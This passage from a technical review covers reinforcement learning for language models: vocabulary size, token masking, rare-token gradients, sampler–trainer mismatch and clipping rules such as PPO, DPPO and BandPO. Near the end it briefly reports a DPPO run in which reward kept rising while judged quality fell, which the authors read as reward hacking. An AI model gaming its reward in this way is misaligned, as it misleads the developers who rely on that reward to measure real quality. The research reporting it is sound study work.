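|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient, constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient, BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| The same with an average-reward baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | not tested | 29.38 |

In the new domain, the constant reward sharpened the distribution more than any other method but gained nothing. Sharpening therefore can't explain the gains of 4.5 points from the best policy gradient run, which used a baseline and a temperature of 0.95, and 6.7 points from minimum risk training. In the familiar domain, even the best method gained only about half a point, close to what Choshen and colleagues had found with a model trained further on its own pretraining data.

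Supervised fine-tuning scored 2.3 points higher than minimum risk training. It trained on the reference translations, while the other methods used only scores. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also point out that all of the reinforcement learning methods would fail if they started from a random policy, because it would never sample a translation with a reward above zero.

Correct tokens rose from low ranks during training, especially at a higher sampling temperature, but sampling rare tokens more often did not reliably improve translation. In the new domain, the plain policy gradient scored 21.58 at a temperature of 1.2 and 23.82 at 0.8.

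### Cutting the vocabulary to 1,000 tokens

Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues (2022) varied the number of tokens, which neither side of this dispute did. In *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation*, they trained translation models with target vocabularies of either 1,000 tokens or 17,000 to 31,000. They pretrained each model on 200,000 to 285,000 sentence pairs, then applied minimum risk training mixed with some supervised learning.

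| Translation into English from | Large vocabulary, before and after RL | Gain | 1,000 tokens, before and after RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 25.07, 25.67 | 0.60 | 21.83, 23.23 | 1.40 |
| Czech | 15.16, 15.33 | 0.17 | 13.79, 14.62 | 0.83 |
| Russian | 16.67, 16.90 | 0.23 | 14.63, 15.73 | 1.10 |
| Turkish | 12.76, 12.98 | 0.22 | 10.37, 11.96 | 1.59 |

Reinforcement learning raised BLEU by about one point more with the small vocabulary than with the large one. It also increased the share of correct tokens ranked first by more than twice as much. But in all four languages, the small-vocabulary models scored lower after reinforcement learning than the large-vocabulary models had before it.

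The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of actions. The small-vocabulary models started out weaker, so they had more room to improve. A smaller vocabulary also splits words into more pieces, which doesn't in itself make them easier to sample. If a model gives a rare word a probability of 0.0001 as one token, it might give each of two pieces 0.01, and the chance of sampling both is still 0.0001. But each piece occurs in many words, so training updates it more often, which may explain part of the small-vocabulary models' larger gain.

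A second set of experiments tested sharing between tokens more directly. The output layer of a translation model holds a vector for each token, and if two tokens have similar vectors, training on one also changes the other's probability. Yehudai and colleagues took these vectors from BERT, an earlier language model trained on much more text, and kept them fixed. The final scores averaged 1.5 BLEU points higher than with ordinary vectors. Most of that difference existed before reinforcement learning, because BERT's vectors also improved the supervised model. The average gain from reinforcement learning itself rose from 0.22 to 0.65 BLEU points.

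In a simulation, Yehudai and colleagues made 400 copies of each of ten actions, for a total of 4,000. The learner got to its reward faster if copies of the same action started with identical output vectors, and faster still if those vectors stayed fixed, even though the vectors contained no information about which actions earned rewards. Fixing random vectors instead prevented learning.

Developers have good reasons not to shrink the vocabulary for the sake of reinforcement learning. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) cites growing evidence that larger vocabularies improve next-token prediction and task performance. A larger vocabulary also lets a model generate the same text in fewer tokens. Park and colleagues note that the memory for the extra token vectors is negligible in models with over 100 billion parameters.

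### Why the full vocabulary overstates the problem

A pretrained model rarely chooses among its whole vocabulary, as the measurements in *Back to Basics* showed. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) similarly found that the meaningful tokens were at the top of the distribution before reinforcement learning, while most of the others made no sense in context and had probabilities close to zero. Supervised training has already made those tokens unlikely, so policy gradient training rarely samples them.

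Some training methods rely on a few tokens holding nearly all the probability. *TROLL* (2025) replaces PPO's clipping with a different limit on policy changes, which needs the whole next-token distribution at every position. For a Qwen3 model, this would mean storing 151,936 logits per token, so TROLL keeps only the few top tokens that cover nearly all the probability, plus the sampled token.

The translation simulation was also harder than most current training because it allowed only one best token. A mathematical solution can usually continue in many ways, so the model doesn't need to find the exact token in a human reference. If 100 tokens could each lead to the right answer and each had a probability of 0.001, the policy would choose one of them every ten samples on average.

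Shared weights also make the formula $\alpha\,p_a A_a$ less exact, because the derivation treats every logit in every state as a separate parameter. A token that is rare after one phrase may be common after another, so what the model learns in one context can raise the token's probability in others. It can also make the policy worse in those contexts.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested a prediction about entropy that follows from the same kind of logit update and found only weak correlations with real training runs. The derivation assumes plain gradient steps, but these models are usually trained with other optimisers, which adds another discrepancy. Although the formula explains well why rare tokens learn slowly, it is therefore a poor way to forecast a training run.

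None of this helps if the model is unlikely to sample any good response. It then needs supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, as Wang and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B did, because supervised learning can raise a rare token's probability without the model having to sample that token.

### Masking unlikely tokens

Another approach is to keep the vocabulary but exclude most of it at each step. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, suspected that the size of the action space was a core cause of unstable training. Their algorithm, natural language policy optimization (NLPO), adds a mask to PPO, based on a copy of the policy that is updated only periodically. At each position, NLPO finds the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability under the copy exceeds a threshold $p$, as in top-p sampling. The current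 policy then samples only from that set.

In tests on seven text generation tasks with models of up to 220 million parameters, NLPO generally did better than PPO, though sometimes only slightly. When GPT-2 was used to continue film reviews in a positive tone, NLPO with $p = 0.9$ scored 0.611 for sentiment, compared with 0.602 for PPO. When both started from a supervised model, PPO was slightly ahead, at 0.626 to 0.620. Removing the KL penalty raised PPO's score much more, to 0.838, but made the text less natural.

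Stricter masks lowered the score to 0.588 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.579 at $p = 0.1$, both below PPO without a mask. They should have raised it if the number of available tokens were the main obstacle. Ramamurthy and colleagues credit NLPO's advantage mainly to the extra constraint the mask puts on the policy. Because the mask comes from a recent copy of the policy, it reflects what the model has learned about the task since training began, unlike a KL penalty toward the original model. On this explanation, NLPO works more like a trust region than a way to reduce the number of available tokens.

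The expected update also makes masking risky. The policy learns slowly about a token with probability 0.0001, but it can't sample a masked token at all, so it never receives a reward for choosing one. Ramamurthy and colleagues warn that the mask will remove the wrong tokens if the starting policy has learned little about the task.

DeepSeek uses a mask of this kind in large-scale training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes sampling responses with top-p and saving the permitted tokens at each position, so that training can apply the same mask. Otherwise the sampling and training probabilities would not match. If the permitted tokens hold 90% of the probability, a token with probability 0.50 in the full distribution has probability 0.56 under the mask, so PPO's ratio for that token would start at 0.9 instead of 1. DeepSeek found that top-p sampling with matching masks kept the model's language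 consistent during reinforcement learning. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) masks only far rarer tokens, to avoid numerical errors.

When a task has a fixed set of valid actions, the mask doesn't have to depend on the policy. *AcceRL* (2026) trains a robot-control model built on Llama 2 and cuts its output layer to the roughly 256 tokens that represent robot movements. *VAM* (2026), a chess study, instead lists the legal moves in the prompt and leaves the logits unchanged. The model can still write an illegal move, but that ends the episode with a penalty.

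General text has no such list of valid tokens. Yang and colleagues report in their survey that keeping the full vocabulary is still the most common choice.

### Larger units of action

An agent's environment responds to whole commands rather than individual tokens, so a learner can also treat a command or a longer piece of behaviour as one action. *Latent Action Reparameterization for Efficient Agent Inference* (2026) learns such units from recorded agent runs, each covering several steps. Agents using these units need fewer tokens and less time, and succeed at least as often. These results mainly show how efficiently agents run, and don't establish that policy gradients learn better over the new units.

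*RLiD* tests that question more directly. The model reads a menu of possible actions, each labelled with a single character, and assigns probabilities to the labels in one pass without writing any text. PPO's clipped objective then trains those probabilities. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained this way solved 44.5% of Sokoban puzzles, compared with 16.3% for a policy that wrote its answer as text and 5.9% for one that first wrote up to 30 words of reasoning.

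Having fewer actions was not enough to produce this gain. Sokoban has only four moves, but without a penalty for favouring particular labels, the menu policy collapsed onto one label and also solved just 5.9%. On Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle, the menu policy scored 44.4% and the text policies 32.0% and 30.7%, but most of the lead again came from the label penalty. The menu's practical benefit may be that it makes such a bias easy to see and correct.

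RLiD's best-known comparison uses ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The full procedure trained a policy to choose actions from a menu, then trained a text-writing model to imitate it. The text-writing model succeeded in 99.3% of unseen games after 12.7 GPU-hours, compared with 86.6% after 17.3 GPU-hours for token-level reinforcement learning. RLiD's model also received a compact record of the places it had visited and the objects it had found there. Without that record, a text-writing model trained in the same way succeeded in 90.5% of games, so much of the advantage came from the record.

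Choosing from a menu also means giving up written reasoning. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the menu policy scored 78.6% with Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 75.9% for token-level training. With Qwen3.5-2B, which already answered better when it reasoned in writing, token-level training scored 85.8% and the menu policy 84.0%, but token-level training used about four times as much compute.

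## Why do rare tokens destabilise training?

A policy seldom samples a token with probability 0.001, so it learns about such tokens slowly. When it does sample one, though, the update is large. Suppose the model gives its top token a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest equally among 100 tokens, at 0.001 each. The formula for the squared size of $e_y - p$ then gives these figures:

| Sampled token | Share of samples | Gradient size | Share of expected squared gradient |
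|---|---|---|---|
| The top token | 90% | 0.10 | 5% |
| Any of the 100 rare tokens | 10% | 1.34 | 95% |

A rare token's gradient is about 13 times as large as the top token's, and much of it acts on the top token's logit. If both tokens have the same positive advantage, sampling the rare token once lowers that logit by as much as nine samples of the top token raise it.

### How rare tokens move common ones

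*Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo et al., 2025) shows that the same pattern holds inside the network. If no layer stretches or shrinks gradients beyond fixed limits, then for a given advantage, the size of a token's gradient at any layer lies between two multiples of $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability.

One test of the effect used GRPO and Qwen2.5-7B on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver has to work out who is lying. Updating the model only on tokens with probability below 0.25 changed the probabilities of all tokens in much the same way as updating it on all tokens. The probabilities of tokens above 0.75 changed more under this update than when the model was updated on those tokens alone. After an ordinary update, slightly fewer than half of the tokens above 0.75 with a positive advantage had become more probable, although the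 update is meant to make such tokens more probable.

Yang and colleagues propose two remedies. Advantage reweighting multiplies each token's advantage by $1 - w(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. With $w = 0.3$, the factor is 0.70 for a token with probability 0.001 and 0.97 for one with probability 0.9, so the rare token's gradient is still almost ten times as large. Low-probability token isolation, or Lopti, first updates the model on tokens with probability up to 0.5, then on the rest. If the first update wrongly makes a common token less probable, that token's gradient grows, and the second update corrects the error more strongly. Reversing the order gave worse results than plain GRPO, and training collapsed after the fourth epoch.

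On the puzzles, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, reweighting improved on plain GRPO by 35.9%, Lopti by 38.5%, and the two together by 46.2%. The gains in mathematics were about one percentage point. On one training set, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 38.98% with GRPO, 40.01% with reweighting and 39.59% with Lopti, and combining the two methods gave no further improvement. Reweighting also needs tuning, since values of $w$ outside 0.2 to 0.3 could give worse results than GRPO on the puzzles.

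GRPO did much worse when Yang and colleagues left the common tokens out of training. This seems to conflict with *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, where discarding the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy helped a large model. But the experiments used different models and tasks, and they discarded somewhat different tokens, because a common token can occur where entropy is fairly high.

### Two programs with the same weights

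These large gradients also depend on probabilities that are slightly wrong. Training usually runs two programs on the same weights. A fast inference engine, such as vLLM, samples the responses, and a separate trainer computes the gradients. Computers round as they add, so the order of additions can change the result. In BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training, adding 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right gives 256, because 257 rounds back to 256, but adding the two ones first gives 258. The engine and the trainer add in different orders and may store intermediate results at different precision, so their probabilities can differ. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) explains that even a single program can give different probabilities for the same text when the batch size changes.

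The data are therefore slightly off-policy before the first update. If the trainer recomputes the old probabilities itself, PPO's ratio still starts at exactly 1, so the difference can't trigger clipping.

The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks the model uses. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes recording those choices during sampling and reusing them in training, which DeepSeek found crucial for stability.

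The zero-mismatch study built an inference engine, VeXact, to measure the damage. Its probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. In REINFORCE training of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the run using the ordinary engine began to degrade after step 280. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067, while the run using VeXact reached 0.534. Only the engine differed, so the mismatch alone was enough to cause the decline.

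In a related experiment, the average error per token was small, but for a few tokens the sampler's and trainer's log-probabilities differed by nearly 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability. Large errors also occur among plausible continuations. In one solution, the sampler continued "The problem states" with "that", while the trainer assigned 56% probability to a colon and a line break. The VeXact experiments show that mismatch can cause collapse, but not that rare tokens are responsible.

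### Pruning the far tail

Li and colleagues make the case against rare tokens in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*. They model the mismatch as an error of at most $\varepsilon$ in each logit. A token's log-probability is $z_a - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, so a small error in its own logit counts with weight $1-p_a$. The errors in all the other logits have a combined weight of $1-p_a$ as well. In the worst case they push in opposite directions, and the error in the log-probability satisfies

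$$|\Delta_a| \le 2\varepsilon\,(1-p_a).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the probability can be off by about 0.2% for a token at 0.9 and 2% for a token at 0.001.

Errors on sampled tokens don't average out either. As an exaggerated example, suppose the sampler's probability for a rare token is double the trainer's in 50% of cases and half the trainer's in the rest. The sampler draws the token four times as often when it overestimates as when it underestimates, so 80% of the draws come from overestimates. Li and colleagues derive the same bias towards overestimates for small, normally distributed errors. The bias is almost zero for tokens with a probability close to 1.

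Over a long response, such errors compound. If the sampler overestimates the probability of each of 1,000 tokens by 0.1%, it gives the whole response about 2.7 times the probability that the trainer does. In theory, weighting each response by the inverse of that ratio removes the bias, but some weights become tiny where the mismatch is worst, and the gradient gets very noisy.

Dynamic vocabulary pruning removes very unlikely tokens from the objective. At each position, it keeps only tokens whose probability is at least $e^{-13}$ (about 2.3 millionths) times that of the most likely token, then rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The sampler and the trainer each apply this rule to their own probabilities.

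Li and colleagues tested pruning on mathematics with RLOO and Qwen3-14B-Base, sampling 16 responses per prompt of up to 16,384 tokens. Plain RLOO collapsed early, as the gap between the two programs' distributions grew rapidly. Capping the importance weights of individual tokens slowed this, but the mismatch persisted. Pruning kept the gap stable. The best run combined pruning with masked importance sampling, another correction for the mismatch, and scored 26.55% higher on AIME 2025 than plain RLOO did at its peak.

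The theory does not explain why the cutoff should be so low. Under the bound, a token with probability 0.1 can already have 90% of the maximum error. Li and colleagues say that relative errors explode below their cutoff, but in their own error model these are at most about $2\varepsilon$ for every token. In the example at the start of this section, the rule would keep all 100 rare tokens, because their probabilities are about 500 times the cutoff. The argument for this cutoff is therefore empirical, based on one language model and one kind of task.

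Pruning also changes what the model is optimising. Li and colleagues prove that the expected reward shifts by at most

$$R_{\max}\, T\,(1 - Z_{\min}),$$

where $T$ is the response length and $Z_{\min}$ is the smallest share of probability that the rule keeps at any position. If the rule never drops more than a millionth, the limit for 16,384 tokens and a maximum reward of 1 is 0.016. If it drops a ten-thousandth at even one position, the limit exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Li and colleagues report that the rule keeps practically all the probability in nearly all contexts, so the real bias is probably far smaller than the worst case.

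A different number format may make pruning unnecessary. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) reports that replacing BF16 with the more precise FP16 virtually eliminates the mismatch. But some developers run the sampler at even lower precision to save time. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown with an 8-bit sampler. The plain policy gradient reached 26.4% accuracy, compared with 46.5% when the sampler used BF16. Score centring, which subtracts the sampler's average gradient at each position, brought accuracy back to 46.5% without removing any tokens.

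### When only the sampler cuts the tail

Rounding shifts every probability a little. The mismatch is much larger when the sampler uses top-p or top-k, which allows only the $k$ most probable tokens, while the trainer computes probabilities over the full vocabulary. DeepSeek truncates the sampling distribution so that tokens with extremely low probability do not become training targets. But unless the trainer applies the same truncation, subtracting a baseline changes the expected gradient.

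The proof that a baseline is harmless assumes that the policy being trained also draws the samples. If the sampler draws from $\mu$ instead of the policy $\pi$, and every token has the same advantage $c$, the expected change in the logits is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z] = \alpha c\,(\mu - \pi).$$

When $c$ is negative, the update moves probability from tokens the sampler allows to tokens it excludes. Rewards cannot correct this shift while those tokens stay excluded.

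Group baselines don't prevent this, even though the advantages in a group add up to zero. Suppose a correct response of 100 tokens has an advantage of +0.5 and a wrong one of 300 tokens has −0.5. If every token counts equally in the loss, the average advantage per token is −0.25. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) proves that for small updates under top-p or top-k sampling, a constant negative advantage raises entropy on average and a constant positive one lowers it.

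Qwen3.5-2B was trained on mathematics with top-k 20 and top-p 0.95 sampling. When unfinished responses counted as failures, the average advantage was negative and entropy exploded. Accuracy on held-out problems fell from 45.8% to 28.1% after 25 steps and to zero after 50. When the loss excluded unfinished responses, the average advantage was positive and entropy fell. With a trainer that renormalised probabilities over the tokens that top-k and top-p allowed, accuracy reached 69.2% after 100 steps.

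Importance weights barely reduced the drift. The weight is the trainer's probability for a token divided by the sampler's, and for every token the sampler allows, it equals the same number, the share of probability that the sampler keeps. Multiplying by this number shrinks the drift but doesn't remove it, and in these experiments 98% of the drift remained. Making four clipped updates per batch made the drift seven times as large.

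Developers now keep the sampler's and trainer's distributions consistent in several ways. DeepSeek replays the sampler's mask in the trainer, and *Stale but Stable* (2026) reports that Microsoft did the same for MAI-Thinking-1. The experiments in that paper instead sampled from the full vocabulary, which needs no mask. NVIDIA's NeMo-RL recomputes the set of allowed tokens from the trainer's own probabilities.

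Wang and colleagues surveyed 19 trainers and found that most sample from the full vocabulary by default. One exception was ROLL, which used top-p 0.7 and top-k 50 with no correction. Of 55 published recipes that disclosed their sampling settings, seven trained with an uncorrected mismatch. Most reports on large models did not disclose these settings, so the share may be different in commercial training.

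### What the tail is worth

Some unlikely tokens start useful lines of reasoning. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps" reasoning sparks when they appear at low probability. During GRPO training, the model gradually stopped sampling these sparks, and its performance then stalled and collapsed. Among low-probability tokens, these words had a higher average probability than irrelevant ones such as "cost", so a probability threshold can separate many of them from noise.

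Huang and colleagues' method, Lp-Reg, treats tokens below 2% of the top token's probability as noise. It adds a penalty only when training is about to suppress an unlikely token above that threshold. With Lp-Reg, Qwen3-14B-Base averaged 60.17% on five mathematics benchmarks, 2.66% better than earlier methods. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model for 3,000 steps without collapse.

The harm a cutoff does depends on where it falls. Suppose the top token has probability 0.96 and "wait" has 0.03. Dynamic vocabulary pruning easily keeps "wait", and Lp-Reg protects it. Top-p at 0.95 removes it, because the top token alone exceeds the threshold. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with a 9-billion-parameter model, top-p left only one token to choose from at 60% of positions. Many of those positions, such as the end of a word, probably offered no real choice. But if one of them had a better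 continuation, the model could not sample it, and replaying the mask in the trainer would not help.

Shielding rare tokens from negative updates can also destabilise training. Penalising a sampled rare token mostly raises the top token's logit, which sharpens the distribution. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that restricting these negative updates, as ratio clipping tends to do, raises entropy and drives collapse. Lp-Reg also counteracts negative updates to rare tokens, but its penalty applies only to tokens that are above its noise threshold and, for the 14-billion-parameter model, among the least likely 1% of sampled tokens in each batch.

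## Does clipping the probability ratio still limit the right changes?

*Back to Basics* argued that clipping is rarely necessary when fine-tuning a language model. In its PPO runs, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average for every dataset and base model. Turning off clipping for both the policy and the critic did no harm on Llama-7B and may have helped slightly. The paper concluded that large off-policy updates are rare in this setting and don't do the damage they do in classic reinforcement learning.

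The training settings explain much of this result. The paper's experiments used two gradient steps on each batch, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. As in InstructGPT's training, every ratio is 1 at the first step, so clipping can "be enabled without taking effect" (*Probe with Participation Trophies*, 2026). Clipping could take effect only at the second step, after a single small update.

### When clipping starts to matter

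Even two steps per batch can be enough to make clipping matter. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle. They separated two jobs that the ratio does in the gradient for each token:

$$\mathbf{1}_{\text{clip}}\cdot \hat A_t\cdot \rho_t\cdot \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

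The factor $\rho_t$ corrects for using data from an older policy, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}_{\text{clip}}$ is zero when clipping applies. Removing the correction made little difference, but removing the clipping made training unstable.

The size of the updates seems to matter as well as their number. Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, stayed stable for 300 steps without clipping. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its smaller updates. For example, if one response in a group of eight is correct, dividing by the standard deviation raises that response's advantage from 0.875 to 2.65.

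Asynchronous sampling creates larger gaps between the policies. Some responses take much longer than others, so many systems keep sampling while the trainer updates the weights, and a response may come from a policy many updates old. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) weighted each response by its whole-response ratio $w_i$ and tracked the effective sample size,

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

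If four responses in a batch of 64 have a weight of 8 and the other 60 have a weight of 0.1, the batch is equivalent to fewer than six equally weighted responses. This number is called the effective sample size. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics with data up to ten updates old, the effective sample size collapsed and then accuracy did too, even though the weights were capped at 8. Huang and colleagues therefore shrink the learning rate when the effective sample size falls, and use a baseline that accounts for the weights. On a task with tool use, their method matched the best accuracy of synchronous training in about 42 hours instead of 105.

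Training–inference mismatch also makes data off-policy, even before the first update. For these reasons, the low clipping rate in *Back to Basics* does not apply to training in general.

### Why one token's ratio is a poor measure

A different objection is that clipping limits the wrong quantity. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, published at the ICML conference. The theory behind trust regions limits the divergence between whole distributions. One such divergence is total variation, the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others:

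$$D_{\text{TV}}(\mu,\pi)=\tfrac12\sum_a|\mu(a)-\pi(a)|=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[|\rho(a)-1|\big].$$

Let $\mu$ be the policy that sampled the data, $\pi$ the policy being trained, and $\rho=\pi/\mu$ the probability ratio. PPO compares $|\rho-1|$ with $\varepsilon$ only for the sampled token, so it relies on a single-sample estimate of the average of $|\rho-1|$ over tokens drawn from $\mu$.

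Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.2$. If the probability of a token with a positive advantage has risen from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although the probability has risen by less than 0.01. If the probability of a token with a negative advantage has fallen from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.808 and PPO lets the update lower the probability further, although it has already fallen by 0.19.

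The second change would be visible in the ratios of the other tokens, whose combined probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.20, a factor of 20. But the old policy samples one of these tokens only once in a hundred draws on average. The other 99 draws give a ratio of 0.808, which is inside the clipping range. Averaged over many draws, the ratios give the correct total variation of 0.19, but PPO clips each draw's ratio separately.

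Clipping also leaves some updates without a limit. A token whose probability starts above 0.83 can never reach a ratio of 1.2, because its probability can't exceed 1. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) also points out that when the advantage is negative and the ratio is above 1, PPO's minimum selects the unclipped term. If the token that rose to 0.01 had a negative advantage, its gradient would be multiplied by 100. This affects GRPO more than PPO with an accurate critic, because GRPO gives every token in a failed response a negative advantage, including useful ones.

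In practice, clipping mainly affects unlikely tokens. When Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO, most clipped tokens had probabilities below about 0.15. Removing both the upper and lower clipping limits for tokens with probabilities below 0.1 made learning substantially faster and worked better than removing either limit alone. Removing only the upper limit for these tokens did not significantly speed up learning. Removing only the lower limit sped up early learning, but entropy then collapsed and performance fell.

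In another run, the most frequently clipped tokens included numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since". Qi and colleagues take this as evidence that clipping blocks useful learning. But "the" and commas were also among the most frequently clipped tokens, and the rankings don't adjust for how common each token is, so they don't show that clipping affects reasoning words disproportionately.

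### A bound for responses of finite length

The original trust-region theory gives a lower limit on how much a new policy improves on the old one. It subtracts a penalty proportional to $\gamma D^2/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $D$ is the largest total variation in any state. At the usual language-model setting of $\gamma = 1$, this penalty is infinite. For responses of at most $T$ tokens and no discount, Qi and colleagues prove instead that

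$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)\ \ge\ L'_\mu(\pi)-2\xi\,T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2,$$

where $J$ is the expected reward, $\xi$ is the largest possible absolute reward and $D_{\max}$ is the largest total variation at any token position. The estimated improvement is

$$L'_\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R(y)\sum_t(\rho_t-1)\Big].$$

This estimate adds up the effects of changing each token's distribution separately. It ignores interactions between positions, where changing an early token's distribution changes how often the policy reaches later states. The number of pairs of positions that can interact grows with $T(T-1)$, which is why the response length $T$ plays the role of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

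The bound is far too strict to use for setting $D_{\max}$. With 1,000 tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, keeping the penalty below 0.01 would require $D_{\max}$ to be below about 0.00007. If $D_{\max}$ is 0.15, a more practical limit, the penalty is about 45,000.

A second bound in the same theorem replaces the penalty with $4\xi$ times the expected sum of the total variations over the response. This bound is tighter for long responses, but for a 1,000-token response, an average total variation of 0.00025 per token gives a penalty of 1, which makes the guarantee empty. The theory therefore supports limiting total variation, but the thresholds in use come from experiments.

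### Masking by divergence

Qi and colleagues' algorithm, divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), keeps PPO's one-sided design. It drops a token's gradient only if both of these conditions hold:

- The estimated divergence between the sampling policy and the current policy exceeds a threshold $\delta$.
- The update would push the token's ratio further from 1, meaning that the advantage is positive and the ratio above 1, or the advantage is negative and the ratio below 1.

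Computing the divergence over the full vocabulary would take too much memory. The simplest version of DPPO therefore treats the distribution as a choice between the sampled token and everything else, which reduces total variation to $|\mu(a_t)-\pi(a_t)|$. With $\delta = 0.15$, this rule allows the rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 and blocks updates that would further lower the probability of the token that fell from 0.99 to 0.80. Most of the large experiments used $\delta = 0.2$, which would also allow that fall.

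This version still measures only the sampled token. If that token is rare and its probability rises slightly, the measurement misses a 0.19 drop in the top token's probability in the same state. A more complete version tracks the 20 most probable tokens separately, so it would detect the drop. In training, the two versions performed about equally well.

Qi and colleagues compared DPPO with Clip-Higher and CISPO in five training setups on mathematics, using Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. DPPO learned faster than GRPO with Clip-Higher and finished with better results in all five. Training collapsed with Clip-Higher in one setup and with CISPO in another. On the 30-billion-parameter base model, which is a mixture-of-experts model, DPPO did better without replaying the sampler's routing choices than either of the other methods did with replay.

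DPPO also outperformed GRPO when the reward came from a learned model. After 150 steps of training Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the reward was 51.32 with DPPO and 36.70 with GRPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the responses, DPPO's length-adjusted win rate was 80.90%, compared with 77.05% for GRPO and 59.39% before training. By step 450, DPPO's reward had risen to 70.27 but its AlpacaEval score had fallen, which Qi and colleagues interpret as reward hacking.

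### Other ways to change the limit

Clip-Higher, introduced with DAPO, raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to about 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. For a token with probability 0.0001, this raises the maximum only from 0.00012 to 0.000128. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why a larger fixed limit does not solve this. Letting a token's probability rise from 0.08 to 0.48 would require $\varepsilon = 5$, which would not limit increases for a token that starts at 0.8.

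MiniMax's CISPO keeps the gradient of every token and caps only the ratio that multiplies it. Rare tokens therefore always contribute to learning, but the cap doesn't stop an update from pushing the policy further from the one that generated the data.

GSPO uses one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

$$s(y)=\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/T}.$$

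Clipping then applies to the whole response, which matches how GRPO assigns rewards but loses information about individual tokens. If one token in a 1,000-token response has a ratio of 100 and the rest have a ratio of 1, the geometric mean is 1.0046, the same as if every token had a ratio of 1.0046. A token whose probability has doubled also cancels out one whose probability has halved. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves a limit on the number of samples needed when clipping whole-response ratios, but only for a simplified algorithm. It also notes that the benefits of clipping remain poorly understood in theory.

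BandPO still clips the probability ratio but calculates separate limits for each token. Given a maximum divergence $\delta$, it finds the highest and lowest probability that a token can reach if all other tokens keep their relative proportions. For total variation, the limits on the ratio are $1 \pm \delta/p$, where $p$ is the token's old probability, so the allowed change in probability is $\delta$ for every token. The main experiments used KL divergence with $\delta = 0.05$, which lets a token with probability 0.0001 rise to about 0.05 and one with probability 0.99 fall only to about 0.92.

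The table applies each method to the two changes from the earlier example.

| Method | Rise from 0.0001 to 0.01, positive advantage | Fall from 0.99 to 0.80, negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | Blocks a further rise | Allows a further fall |
| Clip-Higher, limits 0.8 and 1.28 | Blocks a further rise | Allows a further fall |
| CISPO, cap of 3 | Allows it, with a weight of 3 instead of 100 | Allows a further fall |
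| GSPO | Depends on the rest of the response | Depends on the rest of the response |
| DPPO, total variation, $\delta = 0.15$ | Allows a further rise | Blocks a further fall |
| BandPO, KL divergence, $\delta = 0.05$ | Allows a further rise | Blocks a further fall |

Li and colleagues tested BandPO by changing only the clipping rule in GRPO. The next table gives average accuracy on three sets of competition problems, with 32 attempts per problem.

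| Model | GRPO | GRPO with Clip-Higher | GRPO with BandPO's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.37 | 39.46 | 40.40 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 17.57 | 20.47 | 22.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.04 | 48.37 | 51.44 |
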